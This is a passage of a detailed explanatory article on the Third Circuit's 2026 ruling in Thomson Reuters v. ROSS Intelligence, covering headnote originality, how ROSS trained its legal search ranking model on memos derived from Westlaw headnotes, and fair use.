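# The Third Circuit's ruling that ROSS Intelligence's AI training on Westlaw headnotes was not fair use

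## The ruling, the parties and the copyright law behind it

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* is a US copyright case about the material that the start-up ROSS used to train an AI search engine for lawyers. On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled in favour of Thomson Reuters. The dispute concerns headnotes, which are short summaries written by editors at the legal database Westlaw, each covering one point of law in a judicial opinion. The court held that copyright protects the headnotes at issue and that ROSS's copying of them was not fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without the owner's permission. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026), this was the first US appeals court ruling on fair use in a dispute over AI training.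 ROSS's search engine answered lawyers' questions with existing passages written by judges. It was not generative AI, which produces new text or images.

Judges Restrepo, Montgomery-Reeves and Bove heard the appeal. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case", although ROSS had presented it as a case about the future of AI in legal work. The judge explained that copyright disputes often involve new technology and that the court applies long-standing principles to it. The panel had to decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether ROSS had used them fairly.

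The panel applied what can fairly be called ordinary law to two hard questions. The trial judge first thought a jury had to settle both, later decided both himself, and still called them hard when he sent them to the appeals court.

### Westlaw and ROSS

Thomson Reuters is an information company that owns the Reuters news agency. Its legal business goes back to the private publishers who printed American court decisions when few official reports existed. One of those publishers, West Publishing, is now part of the company and sued alongside it.

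Westlaw is Thomson Reuters's online research platform. Subscribers pay to search judicial opinions, statutes, law journals and the notes that Westlaw's editors add. Headnotes appear above each opinion, and clicking one takes the reader to the passage it summarises. Westlaw's index, the Key Number System, sorts points of law by topic and number, so a lawyer who has found one useful case can find others on the same point. Westlaw has more than 28 million headnotes and 14 million opinions, according to ROSS Intelligence's *Petition for Certification Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)* (2025). Thomson Reuters has a registered copyright in Westlaw's content, but disclaims any right in what US government officials write as part of their duties, such as judicial opinions.

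ROSS began in 2014 as an entry in a student competition sponsored by IBM. Three students at the University of Toronto, Andrew Arruda, Jimoh Ovbiagele and Pargles Dall'Oglio, wanted to use IBM's Watson system to answer legal questions asked in plain language, without the keyword searches lawyers were used to. They won, founded the company, and a year later joined the start-up programme Y Combinator.

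ROSS had about ten million judicial opinions to search, but it lacked examples that could teach a machine which passages answer which questions. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to use Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor, according to the trial judge, Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. ROSS then bought about 25,000 "bulk memos", training documents whose authors had used Westlaw headnotes to write legal questions.

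### What copyright protects and what fair use excuses

Copyright covers original expression. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that a work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a little creativity, however much labour it took. Anyone may use facts and ideas. Frankfurt Kurnit's *When Copying Isn't Infringement* gives the example of a musician who takes up another musician's style, which is allowed because a style is an idea. Copyright also expires, so Jane Austen's heirs could not stop anyone from retelling *Emma* as the film *Clueless*.

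The Supreme Court held in *Banks v. Manchester* (1888) that copyright does not cover the text of judicial opinions, so ROSS was free to copy and search them. The dispute is only about what Westlaw's editors add to the opinions.

To prove infringement, an owner has to show that it holds a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected parts of the work. For the second requirement, courts ask whether the defendant actually used the work in making its own and whether the result is substantially similar to the work's original elements. On appeal, ROSS did not dispute that its contractors had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for what they did. It could still win by showing either that the headnotes were not original or that the copying was fair use.

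Under 17 U.S.C. § 107, the part of the Copyright Act that deals with fair use, a court weighs at least four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. A critic who quotes a page of a novel to show what is wrong with it has a purpose of their own. A rival publisher who prints the same page for readers to enjoy has the novelist's purpose. Lawyers call a use "transformative" when it has a further purpose or a different character from the original.
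2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A poem gets stronger protection than a guide to the local bus routes, because more of the poem is invention.
3. How much the copier took, and how important that part was. One sentence from a long biography is usually very little. But in a case over President Ford's memoirs, the Supreme Court treated about 300 words as the heart of the book.
4. The effect on the work's value or on the market for it. If students download a scan of a textbook and stop buying the book, the scan has taken the book's place. A harsh review may also cost the book sales, but nobody reads the review as a substitute.

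Judges weigh the four fair use factors together, and the statute gives no formula for doing so. Bibas treated the first and fourth as the most important. Because fair use is a defence, the copier bears the burden of proof.

### From the complaint to the appeal

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in the federal trial court in Delaware in May 2020, alleging copyright infringement and interference with a contract, according to *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, an article the law firm Stevens & Lee wrote before the appeals court ruled. ROSS shut down its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of the litigation. It stayed in the case and, hoping to reopen, asked the court to declare the copyrights invalid and its own conduct lawful.

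In April 2022 the case passed to Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge temporarily assigned to the Delaware court, so the appeal later went to his colleagues.

Both sides asked Bibas for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. A judge may grant it only when no material fact is in real dispute, and must read the evidence in the way that most favours the side opposing the request. In September 2023 Bibas largely refused, concluding that a jury would have to decide whether the headnotes were original and whether ROSS's use was fair.

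The trial was due to start on August 26, 2024. On August 22 Bibas postponed it on his own initiative and invited both sides to argue for summary judgment again. He later wrote that he had been studying the case materials more closely and had realised that his first ruling "had not gone far enough".

Bibas opened his new opinion, issued on February 11, 2025, by writing that "a wise man knows when he is wrong", and reversed himself on both points. He now held that the headnotes were original as a matter of law, that ROSS had infringed 2,243 of them, and that fair use did not excuse the infringement. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Allows Early Appeal of Westlaw AI Fair-Use Decision* (2025), this was the first summary-judgment ruling to reject a fair use defence in a suit over AI training.

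Thomson Reuters had accused ROSS of infringing 21,787 headnotes, the editorial decisions in 500 judicial opinions, and the Key Number System. Bibas's partial judgment left most of these claims for trial. Even for the 2,243 headnotes, a jury had to decide whether some of the copyrights had expired.

A party in a US federal court can normally appeal only when the whole case is over. Section 1292(b) of the federal judicial code is an exception, which the Fifth Circuit (2025), another federal appeals court, called "narrow". It allows an interlocutory appeal, meaning an appeal on a legal question before the case has finished, if the question controls the outcome, there is substantial ground for disagreement about the answer, and an early answer would help end the litigation.

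ROSS asked for such an appeal, Thomson Reuters opposed it, and Bibas granted it on April 4, 2025. He gave his reasons on May 23 in another opinion with the same case name, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2025). He saw room for disagreement because he had considered the same precedents in his two summary-judgment opinions and reached different results. He was still confident in the second opinion. But if it was wrong, an expensive copyright trial would be unnecessary, and its cost might threaten the survival of a company already short of money. He put the trial on hold until the appeals court answered.

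Bibas certified two questions: whether the headnotes and the Key Number System are original as a matter of law, and whether ROSS's use of the headnotes was fair. The Third Circuit accepted the appeal on June 17, 2025, in a one-page order that Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright case* reported. ROSS never challenged the originality of the Key Number System in its briefs, so the panel treated that issue as forfeited, and its originality ruling covers only the headnotes.

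ROSS argued on appeal that headnotes follow the words of judges, which belong to the public, and that using them to invent a new technology is fair in any case. Thomson Reuters replied that ROSS, a competitor, had copied its editors' creative work to build a substitute for Westlaw, even though ROSS already had all the judicial opinions it needed. Before the hearing, the court also ordered both sides to write about one of its own recent decisions, *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes*. LawNext reported that each side claimed the decision supported its position.

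The panel heard oral argument in Philadelphia on June 11, 2026. Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported that day, in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, that the judges spent much of the argument on whether ROSS had built a market substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. Stevens & Lee thought the panel also looked sceptical of ROSS on originality.

The court issued its decision on September 29 but filed the opinion under seal, so the public at first learned only who had won. The court released the text the next day, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. The panel affirmed the 2025 judgment but differed from Bibas on one of the four fair use factors, the amount taken, which he had found favored ROSS.

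| Question | Bibas, 2023 | Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the headnotes original? | For a jury | Yes | Yes |
| Factor 1: purpose and character | For a jury | Favours Thomson Reuters | Favours Thomson Reuters |
| Factor 2: nature of the work | Undecided, leaning to ROSS | Favours ROSS | Slightly favours ROSS |
| Factor 3: amount taken | Undecided, leaning to ROSS | Favours ROSS | Favours Thomson Reuters |
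| Factor 4: effect on the market | For a jury | Favours Thomson Reuters | Favours Thomson Reuters |
| Was the use fair? | For a jury | No | No |

The affirmance does not end the lawsuit, because the appeal did not cover the claims that Bibas had left for trial. But it is already binding precedent for federal trial judges in the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Later three-judge panels of the same court must also follow it, unless the full court rehears the case or the Supreme Court takes a different view. Federal judges elsewhere can adopt or reject the reasoning, including those in California and New York, where authors and publishers have brought the best-known suits against generative AI companies.

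## How ROSS trained its search engine on questions taken from headnotes

ROSS began as a student project in a University of Toronto course, where IBM had given students access to Watson. In December 2014, five teams competed to build a legal application with it. ROSS's three founders were on the winning team, which had five members and pitched an electronic paralegal called Ross, according to the University of Toronto. The team then competed in New York against nine other North American institutions, according to the university's *AI success story*. The Varsity's *U of T students place second at IBM Watson University Competition* (2015) reports that the team came second.

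By 2010, Westlaw and its rival Lexis already offered the plain-language search that the founders had in mind, according to Thomson Reuters' *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025). ROSS entered the market in 2015, promising faster and more accurate answers, and later replaced Watson with a system of its own.

### The missing training examples

ROSS had bought a collection of judicial opinions and could use an open-source search tool to find passages that shared keywords with a lawyer's question. But a passage can share most of a question's words without answering it, so ROSS also needed a program to rank the passages by how well they answered the question.

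ROSS planned to build that program using machine learning. As Montgomery-Reeves explained in the appeals court's opinion, such software analyses paired examples of inputs and outputs until it can recognise which outputs suit which inputs. ROSS therefore needed thousands of legal questions, each with passages that somebody had already marked as good or bad answers.

Westlaw had something close to what ROSS needed, because each headnote links to the passage it summarises. If someone turns the headnote into a question, the linked passage is very likely a good answer. But Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence, and Bibas (2023) noted in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that it does not let any customer use Westlaw to develop a competing platform. ROSS tried other ways into Westlaw, but it got its training examples by paying another company to write them.

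That company was LegalEase Solutions, which does legal work for other firms and was a Westlaw customer. It brought in a subcontractor, Morae Global. According to ROSS Intelligence's *Redacted Page Proof Brief for Appellant* (2025), ROSS paid $1 million for the 25,000 memos ($40 each), which contained between 100,000 and 150,000 answers. This was a lot of money for a start-up that raised $8.7 million from investors in 2017.

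The two sides disagree about how much ROSS knew about its contractors' methods. ROSS says it expected LegalEase to use any reliable legal database and learned only later that the questions came from headnotes. In 2023 Bibas thought Thomson Reuters had strong evidence that ROSS knew LegalEase was using Westlaw. He added that merely using Westlaw for legal research is not infringement.

### From headnote to bulk memo

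LegalEase organised the work around Westlaw's Key Number System. In guides that Thomson Reuters reproduced in its brief, the contractors told staff to open a topic, go through its key numbers and write one memo for every headnote. One heading on forgery had 293 headnotes, so it would yield 293 memos.

The instruction for writing the question was "make the statement a question". One guide turned the headnote "Under Nevada law, abandonment of property may be inferred from acts done" into "May abandonment of property under Nevada Law be inferred from acts done", which has the same twelve words in a different order. Bibas noted in 2025 that LegalEase had also told its lawyers not to just copy and paste headnotes into the questions, but the Nevada example suggests that they could comply by reordering the words.

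The contractors then added four to six quotations from judicial opinions to each memo and graded each one "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". Every memo needed at least one quotation at each grade. The "great" quotation was most often the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so the contractors relied on the Westlaw editors' wording and their choice of passage. They wrote some memos by hand and, for a time, used a bot that scraped text.

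The courts have sealed most of the headnotes and memo questions, so the example below is invented, including the law in it. Suppose a judge writes:

Mrs Hale left a piano in the flat when her lease ended. The landlord could not sell it until he had written to her and given her thirty days to fetch it.

A Westlaw editor might summarise this in a headnote: "A landlord may sell a former tenant's abandoned belongings only after giving written notice and waiting thirty days." The author of the memo turns the headnote into a question: "May a landlord sell a former tenant's abandoned belongings only after giving written notice and waiting thirty days?" The graded answers could look like this:

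| Grade | How well the passage answers | Invented passage |
|---|---|---|
| Great | Completely | The passage about Mrs Hale's piano |
| Good | Mostly | "A landlord who means to sell a tenant's furniture must first write to the tenant." |
| Topical | Somewhat | "Furniture that a tenant leaves in a flat still belongs to the tenant." |
| Irrelevant | Not at all | "A landlord must return a former tenant's deposit within thirty days of receiving written notice." |

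The passage about the deposit shares more words with the question than the passage about the piano does, so a simple keyword search could easily rank it first.

### How the grades train a ranking model

ROSS Intelligence said in its brief that it removed very common words, such as "is" and "of", from the finished memos and reduced the rest to their dictionary forms, so that "swam" and "swum" both became "swim". It then compared each passage with its question using 27 measurements, called features. A simple feature might count the words that the two share. ROSS said its features also captured how words relate to each other, so that the system could tell "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". Each passage became a set of measurements labeled with its grade, from 0 to 3.

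ROSS used this data to train LambdaMART, an open-source ranking model. LambdaMART is built from many small decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the features. It scores each passage by adding up the results from all the trees, then ranks the passages from highest score to lowest.

During training, LambdaMART compares the passages for one question in pairs. A memo with one passage at each of the four grades gives six pairs. Each new tree raises the score of the better passage in a pair and lowers the score of the worse one. The adjustment is largest when the model ranks the two in the wrong order and the mistake affects the top of the list.

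In the invented example, an untrained model might score the deposit passage above the piano passage because it shares more words with the question. The grades show this order is wrong. After thousands of similar corrections, the model gives less weight to shared words wherever other features predict the grades better. It can then rank passages for questions that were not in any memo.

ROSS also paid for bad answers, because a model trained on memos with only great passages couldn't learn what separates them from bad ones. "You need that wrong answer," its lawyer, Mark Davies, told the judges at oral argument, according to the transcript of the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026).

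ROSS's trial lawyer told Bibas that the company had discarded some memos, trained its model on 80% of the rest, and held back the other 20% to test the model (validation).

Davies told the appeals judges that ROSS used deep neural networks, the same fundamental technology as ChatGPT. ROSS's own brief only partly supports this. ROSS wrote that its search engine used neural language models to work out what a question meant, but the model it described training on the graded memos was LambdaMART, which uses decision trees rather than neural networks.

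### What the lawyer saw

When a lawyer entered a question, the keyword tool retrieved a first set of passages and the trained model ranked them, best match first. Within milliseconds the lawyer had a list of quotations from judicial opinions. Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025) states that users never saw the headnotes. ROSS's search engine searched only opinions, so a headnote's wording could appear in the results only where the editor had quoted the judge.

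At oral argument, Montgomery-Reeves contrasted ROSS's product with ChatGPT, which can draft a legal brief or suggest what to say to an insurance company. Davies agreed that ROSS's product did neither. He said the founders could have made it generate answers but chose to have it quote opinions, partly because a system that only quotes opinions cannot make things up. He also objected that the word "generative" has no technical meaning.

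The distinction is clear enough for this product, whatever the difficulties elsewhere. LambdaMART produces scores, and it cannot write a sentence.

### From 21,787 headnotes to 2,243

Thomson Reuters contended that all of the roughly 25,000 memo questions were copies and accused ROSS of infringing 21,787 headnotes. Copying was hard to prove from the wording alone. If a headnote quoted a judge word for word, a memo question with the same words could have come straight from the opinion, which anyone may copy.

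The clearest evidence of copying is a question that closely matches the headnote where the headnote differs from the opinion. In the invented example, the question contains the phrase "a former tenant's abandoned belongings", which is the editor's wording rather than the judge's.

ROSS's expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross, paired each memo question with the headnote most like it, and each headnote with the most similar passage in the opinion. She rated both similarities from one to five. In 3,384 instances, the question was close to the headnote but the headnote was not a close copy of the opinion. The two sides disputed whether valid copyright registrations still covered 554 of these headnotes. Thomson Reuters asked for judgment on the other 2,830.

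Thomson Reuters argued that the expert had in effect admitted copying. In 2023 Bibas did not think this was enough for a ruling without trial, and he divided the 2,830 into three groups:

- He set aside 1,623 headnotes because Thomson Reuters had left them off its list when he ordered it to say exactly what ROSS had copied.
- He left 1,019 to a jury. ROSS had evidence that, for these, the headnote was identical to the opinion or the memo question was closer to the opinion than to the headnote.
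- ROSS had raised no specific objection to the remaining 188. Bibas found those questions substantially similar to the headnotes, but a jury still had to decide whether the headnotes were original.

By 2025 Bibas had changed his mind about the 1,623 headnotes and put them back into the case, because ROSS had filed its expert's report on the same day that Thomson Reuters filed its list, so Thomson Reuters had had no chance to study the report first. He then went through all 3,384 headnotes himself, comparing each one with the memo question and the opinion.

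Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters only where the question very closely tracked the headnote but not the opinion, and where he thought no reasonable jury could disagree. That was true of 2,243 of the 2,830 headnotes, about four-fifths. Substantial similarity depends on how an ordinary user would see the two works, and Bibas pointed out that, as a lawyer and judge, he was an ordinary user of headnotes.

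Thomson Reuters had also asked for judgment on a separate batch of 5,367 headnotes. Bibas had earlier ordered ROSS to list the headnotes that quoted opinions word for word or nearly so, and ROSS had left these 5,367 off its list. Thomson Reuters took the omission as an admission that they were protected. Bibas replied that the omission might show that the headnotes differed from the opinions, but not that anyone had copied them into memo questions. He left this batch for trial.

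The figure of 2,243 therefore covers only the clearest cases, and the contractors could have used many more headnotes.

Besides the memos, LegalEase sent ROSS 500 opinions with Westlaw's annotations still attached and a list of 91 topics from the Key Number System. ROSS said it did nothing with the opinions and considered the topics only for an experiment in sorting legal questions, which it abandoned.

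### What ROSS stopped contesting

In the trial court, ROSS admitted that headnotes had "influenced" the questions but said lawyers had drafted them. Thomson Reuters said the questions were essentially headnotes with question marks at the end. The parties also disputed who was responsible, because LegalEase and Morae Global had written the memos. In 2023, Bibas left a jury to decide whether ROSS had known about any infringement by LegalEase and contributed to it.

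ROSS dropped both disputes, over copying and over responsibility, but only for the appeal. The headnotes outside the 2,243 still await trial.

Montgomery-Reeves asked at oral argument whether ROSS could have written its questions from the same opinions, and Davies also conceded that it could.

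## Whether headnotes are original enough for copyright

If headnotes are not original, ROSS was free to copy them, and courts do not need to decide whether the copying was fair use. ROSS therefore made originality the first issue in its appeal.

### What the telephone directory case requires

Under *Feist*, a work is original if it was independently created and shows a little creativity. Rural, a small telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its customers' names, towns and numbers in alphabetical order. Feist, which published directories for larger areas, asked for a licence to use the listings. Rural refused, and Feist copied them anyway. ROSS similarly turned to Westlaw's headnotes after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, but Feist won its case.

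The Supreme Court held that Rural's effort in gathering the listings did not entitle it to a copyright. The names and numbers were facts that Rural had not invented, and alphabetical order was too obvious to be creative.

A work is independently created if its author did not copy it from someone else, even if the work is not new. If two editors happen to write the same headnote without seeing each other's, each has created it independently. Bibas stressed in 2025 that the threshold for creativity is "extremely low" and that "some creative spark" is enough.

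A headnote that repeats a judge's sentence word for word is unlikely to meet either requirement for originality, independent creation or minimal creativity, because the editor copied the words and added none. If the editor reworded the judge, the dispute is over whether the rewording, and the decisions behind it, show even minimal creativity.

### One headnote or the whole collection

Anyone may copy facts, but *Feist* allows a copyright in a collection of facts if somebody selected or arranged them with a little creativity. That copyright covers only the selection and arrangement. A critic who lists the fifty best restaurants in Philadelphia may own the copyright in the list, but anyone may print the address of a restaurant on it.

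Westlaw's headnotes have a strong claim to protection as a collection, and Judge Bibas held in 2025 that they easily qualify. William Patry, a copyright scholar whose treatises Thomson Reuters publishes, criticised much of that ruling in the Patry Copyright Blog post *Westlaw and AI* (2025), but called the originality of headnote compilations unquestionable. He doubted that the same was true of individual headnotes.

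Whether copyright protects each headnote or only the collection matters because ROSS's contractors used a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. A copyright in the collection alone might have done little for Thomson Reuters, since ROSS could say that it had taken only scattered items. If each headnote is a work in its own right, copying one is enough to infringe.

Bibas also changed his mind about whether to treat headnotes as a compilation. In 2023 he thought the law on compilations fit them poorly, but in 2025 he held that they are a compilation and that "each headnote is an individual, copyrightable work". ROSS Intelligence called the compilation ruling a distraction because the whole dispute depended on comparing individual questions with individual headnotes. Thomson Reuters replied that the contractors had copied the editors' pairing of headnotes with passages and the order in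 which Westlaw arranged the headnotes, as well as their wording.

Brinsa reports that when the appeals court measured how much ROSS had taken, it called each headnote a complete work. This helps Thomson Reuters prove infringement but makes the rest of the lawsuit more work. Bibas had warned that if the company sues over individual headnotes, it has to show which ones its registrations cover and which have passed into the public domain.

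### From overlap to sculpture

In his 2023 ruling, Bibas judged a headnote's originality by its overlap with the judicial opinion it summarized. The more an editor's wording departed from the judge's, the stronger the copyright. The parties disagreed about how Westlaw's editors write headnotes and how closely the headnotes follow the opinions, so he left the question to a jury.

In 2025 the judge looked at the editor's choices instead of how much the headnote's wording differed from the opinion's. He wrote that comparing the editor to a sculptor had made the answer clear to him. A raw block of marble isn't copyrightable, but a statue can be, because the sculptor chose what to cut away. An editor similarly cuts a long opinion down to one point of law. Even a headnote taken word for word is "a carefully chosen fraction of the whole" and expresses the editor's view of what matters in the case.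 On this reasoning, every headnote is original, however much it overlaps with the opinion, so the jury doesn't need to decide the question.

Patry thought the comparison failed because Michelangelo created a figure that had not existed before, whereas the judge's sentence already existed and the editor added nothing to it by cutting away the sentences around it. He accepted that cutting alone might sometimes be creative, as with a shortened Bruckner symphony, but saw little room for creativity where the source is free to copy and what remains is one brief statement of law.

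ROSS cited a Third Circuit precedent, *Southco v. Kanebridge* (2004), to argue that the headnotes were not original. In that case, the full court considered the part numbers that a manufacturer gave its screws. Each digit stood for a feature such as size or material, so anyone who knew the screw and the rules would arrive at the same number. The manufacturer compared its choices to a photographer's. Samuel Alito, then a judge on the court, rejected the comparison and found no creativity in the numbers, because any creativity would have broken the system. ROSS argued that Westlaw's rules constrain its editors in the same way, since a headnote that departs from the judge's meaning is a bad headnote.

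The two cases are less alike than ROSS suggested. Southco's rules allow only one correct number for each screw. A headnote has to be faithful to the opinion, but no formula turns a twenty-page opinion into a particular set of headnotes. Thomson Reuters said that different editors word headnotes differently and that its rival Lexis writes different ones.

### How the appeals court found a creative spark

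Thomson Reuters gives its editors written guidelines for headnotes, which Montgomery-Reeves described in the court's opinion. A headnote must state a point of law rather than the facts of the case or the judge's reasoning. It should be clear and concise, and include only the facts essential to the holding or the legal argument. Editors keep it to 800 characters, or about 130 words, where possible. They generally follow the court's language, but each headnote must "make sense to a reader who doesn't have the opinion".

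These instructions leave the editor with several decisions. A long opinion may make dozens of legal points, and the editor must choose which ones deserve a headnote. The editor must also leave things out to meet the length limit, and add context or rewrite the judge's sentences, which often depend on the text around them. According to Brinsa, the court found the headnotes original because somebody had to decide which points of law mattered and how to express them, which was enough to meet the low standard set in *Feist*.

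ROSS accepted that editors make choices but denied that the choices are creative. It argued that Westlaw trains editors to depart from the judge's words only to make the meaning clearer, so whatever originality a headnote has belongs to the judge. Westlaw's instruction to follow the court's language is good evidence for this. But the instruction applies only "generally", and a headnote must also make sense by itself, which will often give editors reason to depart from the court's wording.

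The judges had questioned ROSS's account at oral argument. Ritti and Whitford report that Montgomery-Reeves pointed to headnotes that condensed long passages into short statements of law, and asked why this was not original enough. ROSS's lawyer called the editors' deviations "trivial". Bove brought up a headnote from a 1953 Virginia case, *Seymour & Burford Buick Corp. v. Richardson*. The headnote's editor had dropped citations and other parts of the opinion and chosen what to highlight. Bove agreed that nobody would call the work remarkably creative, but said that "there are things going on here that go beyond copying".

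Bibas had wanted a jury in 2023, but the court said none was needed because the undisputed evidence showed a creative spark. Thomson Reuters had submitted two declarations from Laurie Oliver, who manages its editing of US cases, about how editors choose the points of law, the number of headnotes and the passages to link. The court said ROSS had never rebutted them. ROSS's own expert had found that the headnotes in this batch were not close copies of the opinions.

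Thomson Reuters' copyright registrations also helped its case. If an owner registers a work within five years of publishing it, the law presumes that the copyright is valid, and the accused copier has to rebut that presumption. On appeal, both sides quoted Westlaw's instructions to its editors and disagreed mainly about whether following them is creative. Judges can decide that without a jury. Bibas noted that the Third Circuit treats a copyright's validity as a question of law, citing a 2019 case about a banana costume.

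The evidence was about human editors. Patry wondered how many headnotes machines now write, given how many opinions come out every day. A headnote written by software without a human author would raise a different problem, which the ruling does not help resolve.

### Three headnotes on a scale

The invented case of Mrs Hale's piano shows how much the answer can depend on the particular headnote. Suppose that, some pages after the sentence about selling the piano, the judge added that a note pinned to the door of the flat does not count as writing to the tenant. An editor could produce any of these:

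| Kind of headnote | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Verbatim quotation | "The landlord could not sell it until he had written to her and given her thirty days to fetch it." |
| Light paraphrase | "A landlord could not sell a tenant's piano until he had written to her and given her thirty days to fetch it." |
| Synthesis | "Before selling belongings that a former tenant has abandoned, a landlord must send written notice, for which a note on the door is not enough, and wait thirty days." |

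The synthesis is the easiest headnote to call original. Its editor combined two passages that were pages apart, putting the door rule in the same headnote as the thirty days. The editor also replaced "piano" with "belongings", a judgement about how broadly the rule applies. A more cautious editor might have written "furniture". Plenty of the headnote's wording did not come from the judge, which supports originality even under the overlap test that Bibas used in 2023.

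The light paraphrase is a harder case because the editor changed only what a reader unfamiliar with the opinion would need to follow the sentence, and most editors would make nearly the same changes. ROSS argued that headnote edits were just as routine as the ones in *Matthew Bender v. West* (1998). In that case the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that West could not copyright routine additions to opinions, such as lawyers' details and extra citations. The court called such edits "obvious, typical, and lacking even minimal creativity".

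Bibas's 2025 opinion includes a made-up headnote of about this kind, based on the Supreme Court's definition of originality in *Feist*. Of its 18 words, 14 appear in the Supreme Court's 37-word sentence. Bibas mostly cut, removing a remark in brackets and a few small words, and changed "possesses" to "has". He used the example to show how to compare a question, a headnote and an opinion, and did not rule on it. But if many of the 2,243 headnotes are similar, those headnotes have very little creative spark.

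The headnotes are still sealed, so outsiders cannot check how closely they follow the opinions. The best public evidence is that ROSS's expert did not rate this batch as near-verbatim, and that Bibas kept only the headnotes whose wording did not closely track the opinion. This suggests that most of them involve more rewriting than his example.

A headnote that is barely original enough for copyright gets only weak protection. ROSS argued that a copy of such a work infringes only if it is virtually identical. Bibas did not formally adopt that test, but he applied its underlying idea that the less protected expression a work contains, the closer a copy must be to infringe. The contractors' questions were close enough because many were headnotes with the words slightly reordered. Someone who read a headnote and explained the same rule in their own words would be much less likely to infringe.

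In this example, quoting the opinion verbatim breaks Westlaw's guidelines because a reader without the opinion cannot tell what "it" is. But many judicial sentences make sense alone, and an editor may copy them. Bibas thought in 2025 that even these copied headnotes are original. He still refused to give Thomson Reuters judgment on any of them, because a question that matched one could have come straight from the opinion.

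According to Brinsa, the appeals court expressly left open whether a verbatim headnote can be original, because none of the 2,243 headnotes at issue was verbatim. The panel therefore affirmed Bibas's judgment without endorsing his furthest claim, that even a verbatim headnote can be original. Bove had sounded sympathetic to that claim at oral argument, remarking that "there is discretion" even in a headnote that ROSS called a "straight copy", but his remark was not a holding. The question could still matter at trial, where Thomson Reuters is pursuing thousands of other headnotes.

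### Whether a free sentence can become owned

ROSS's strongest objection concerns these verbatim headnotes. Anyone may copy a sentence from a judicial opinion, but under Bibas's reasoning, Thomson Reuters gets a copyright in that sentence if a Westlaw editor reprints it above the opinion. A reader could then infringe by copying the sentence from the headnote but not by copying it from the opinion, which ROSS called nonsensical.

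ROSS gave the example of a law clerk who puts the line "summary judgment is a lethal weapon" into a memo for a judge. The line comes from a 1967 appeals court opinion, and ROSS said that West has made it a headnote. ROSS also pointed out that a newspaper that quotes an opinion does not own the quotation. It argued that an editor who picks out a holding has identified a fact about the case, and that under *Feist*, copyright protects creative selections of facts but not the individual facts.

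Thomson Reuters argued mainly that the objection did not fit this case. The 2,243 headnotes were not mere quotations, as ROSS's own expert had found, but ROSS did not mention that finding in its opening brief. ROSS wanted a rule that no headnote can be original, although Bibas had expressly excluded verbatim copies from his judgment. At oral argument, Thomson Reuters's lawyer, Dale Cendali, added that the Supreme Court has long distinguished the law from what people write about it.

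This answer was enough to win the appeal, but it does not resolve ROSS's objection. The law firm Mintz (2025) noticed a related difficulty in Bibas's opinion. ROSS had raised a merger defence, which relies on the rule that wording is unprotected when there are very few ways to express an idea. Bibas rejected it because there are many ways to express a point of law. Yet he also discussed headnotes that use exactly the judge's words, and did not explain how this fits with his reasoning on merger.

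ROSS seems to have the better argument about verbatim headnotes. Choosing one sentence to quote takes some judgement, but in *Feist* the Supreme Court looked for creativity in how a compiler selects and arranges many facts. Even without copyright in single quotations, Thomson Reuters could sue a competitor that copied thousands of verbatim headnotes in Westlaw's order. The claim would rest on Westlaw's selection and arrangement, which Judge Bibas held in 2025 to be original.

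### Why the court did not decide the Key Number System

ROSS had not proposed that the appeals court rule on the Key Number System. According to its brief, Bibas added that question. ROSS argued only about the headnotes, saying that it had never copied the Key Number System and that its model's features came solely from the memos. An appellant normally forfeits any argument it does not raise in its briefs, so the panel did not decide the issue.

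Bibas's 2025 ruling therefore stands for now. ROSS had alleged that a computer program makes most of the decisions about where things go in the index, and that the index's main topics are those of ordinary law school courses. Bibas held that the index would be original even if both were true, because there are many logical ways to divide the law and it was enough that Thomson Reuters had chosen one. Thomson Reuters said that Lexis uses a different system and that ROSS's library expert had admitted there were alternatives.

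Patry thought Bibas decided this too quickly. The Copyright Act excludes any "system" from protection, and a classification that a program produces by rote has no human author. Patry thought the index's size and its century of refinement might well justify a copyright, but he wanted Bibas to identify the human choices in it and address *Southco*, which also concerned a numbering system.

The originality ruling does not settle whether ROSS infringed the index. Thomson Reuters says the contractors named the memo files after Westlaw's topics, while ROSS denies copying the index at all. Bibas left it to a jury to decide whether and how ROSS used the index. Because the panel did not rule on the index, another competitor could still ask the Third Circuit to find it unoriginal.

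## Whether the wording of a headnote can be owned apart from the law it states

Copyright does not protect all original wording. The merger rule excludes words that are practically the only way to state an idea, and the government edicts doctrine excludes what judges and legislators write as part of their jobs. ROSS and its supporters relied on both rules, which could leave a headnote free to copy even if it has the creative spark that *Feist* requires.

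### When an idea has only a few wordings

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to any idea, system, principle or discovery, even if the work describing it is original. The Supreme Court had already drawn this line in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), which concerned a book that taught a new way of keeping accounts. The copyright covered the author's explanation, but anyone could use the method and the ruled forms it required.

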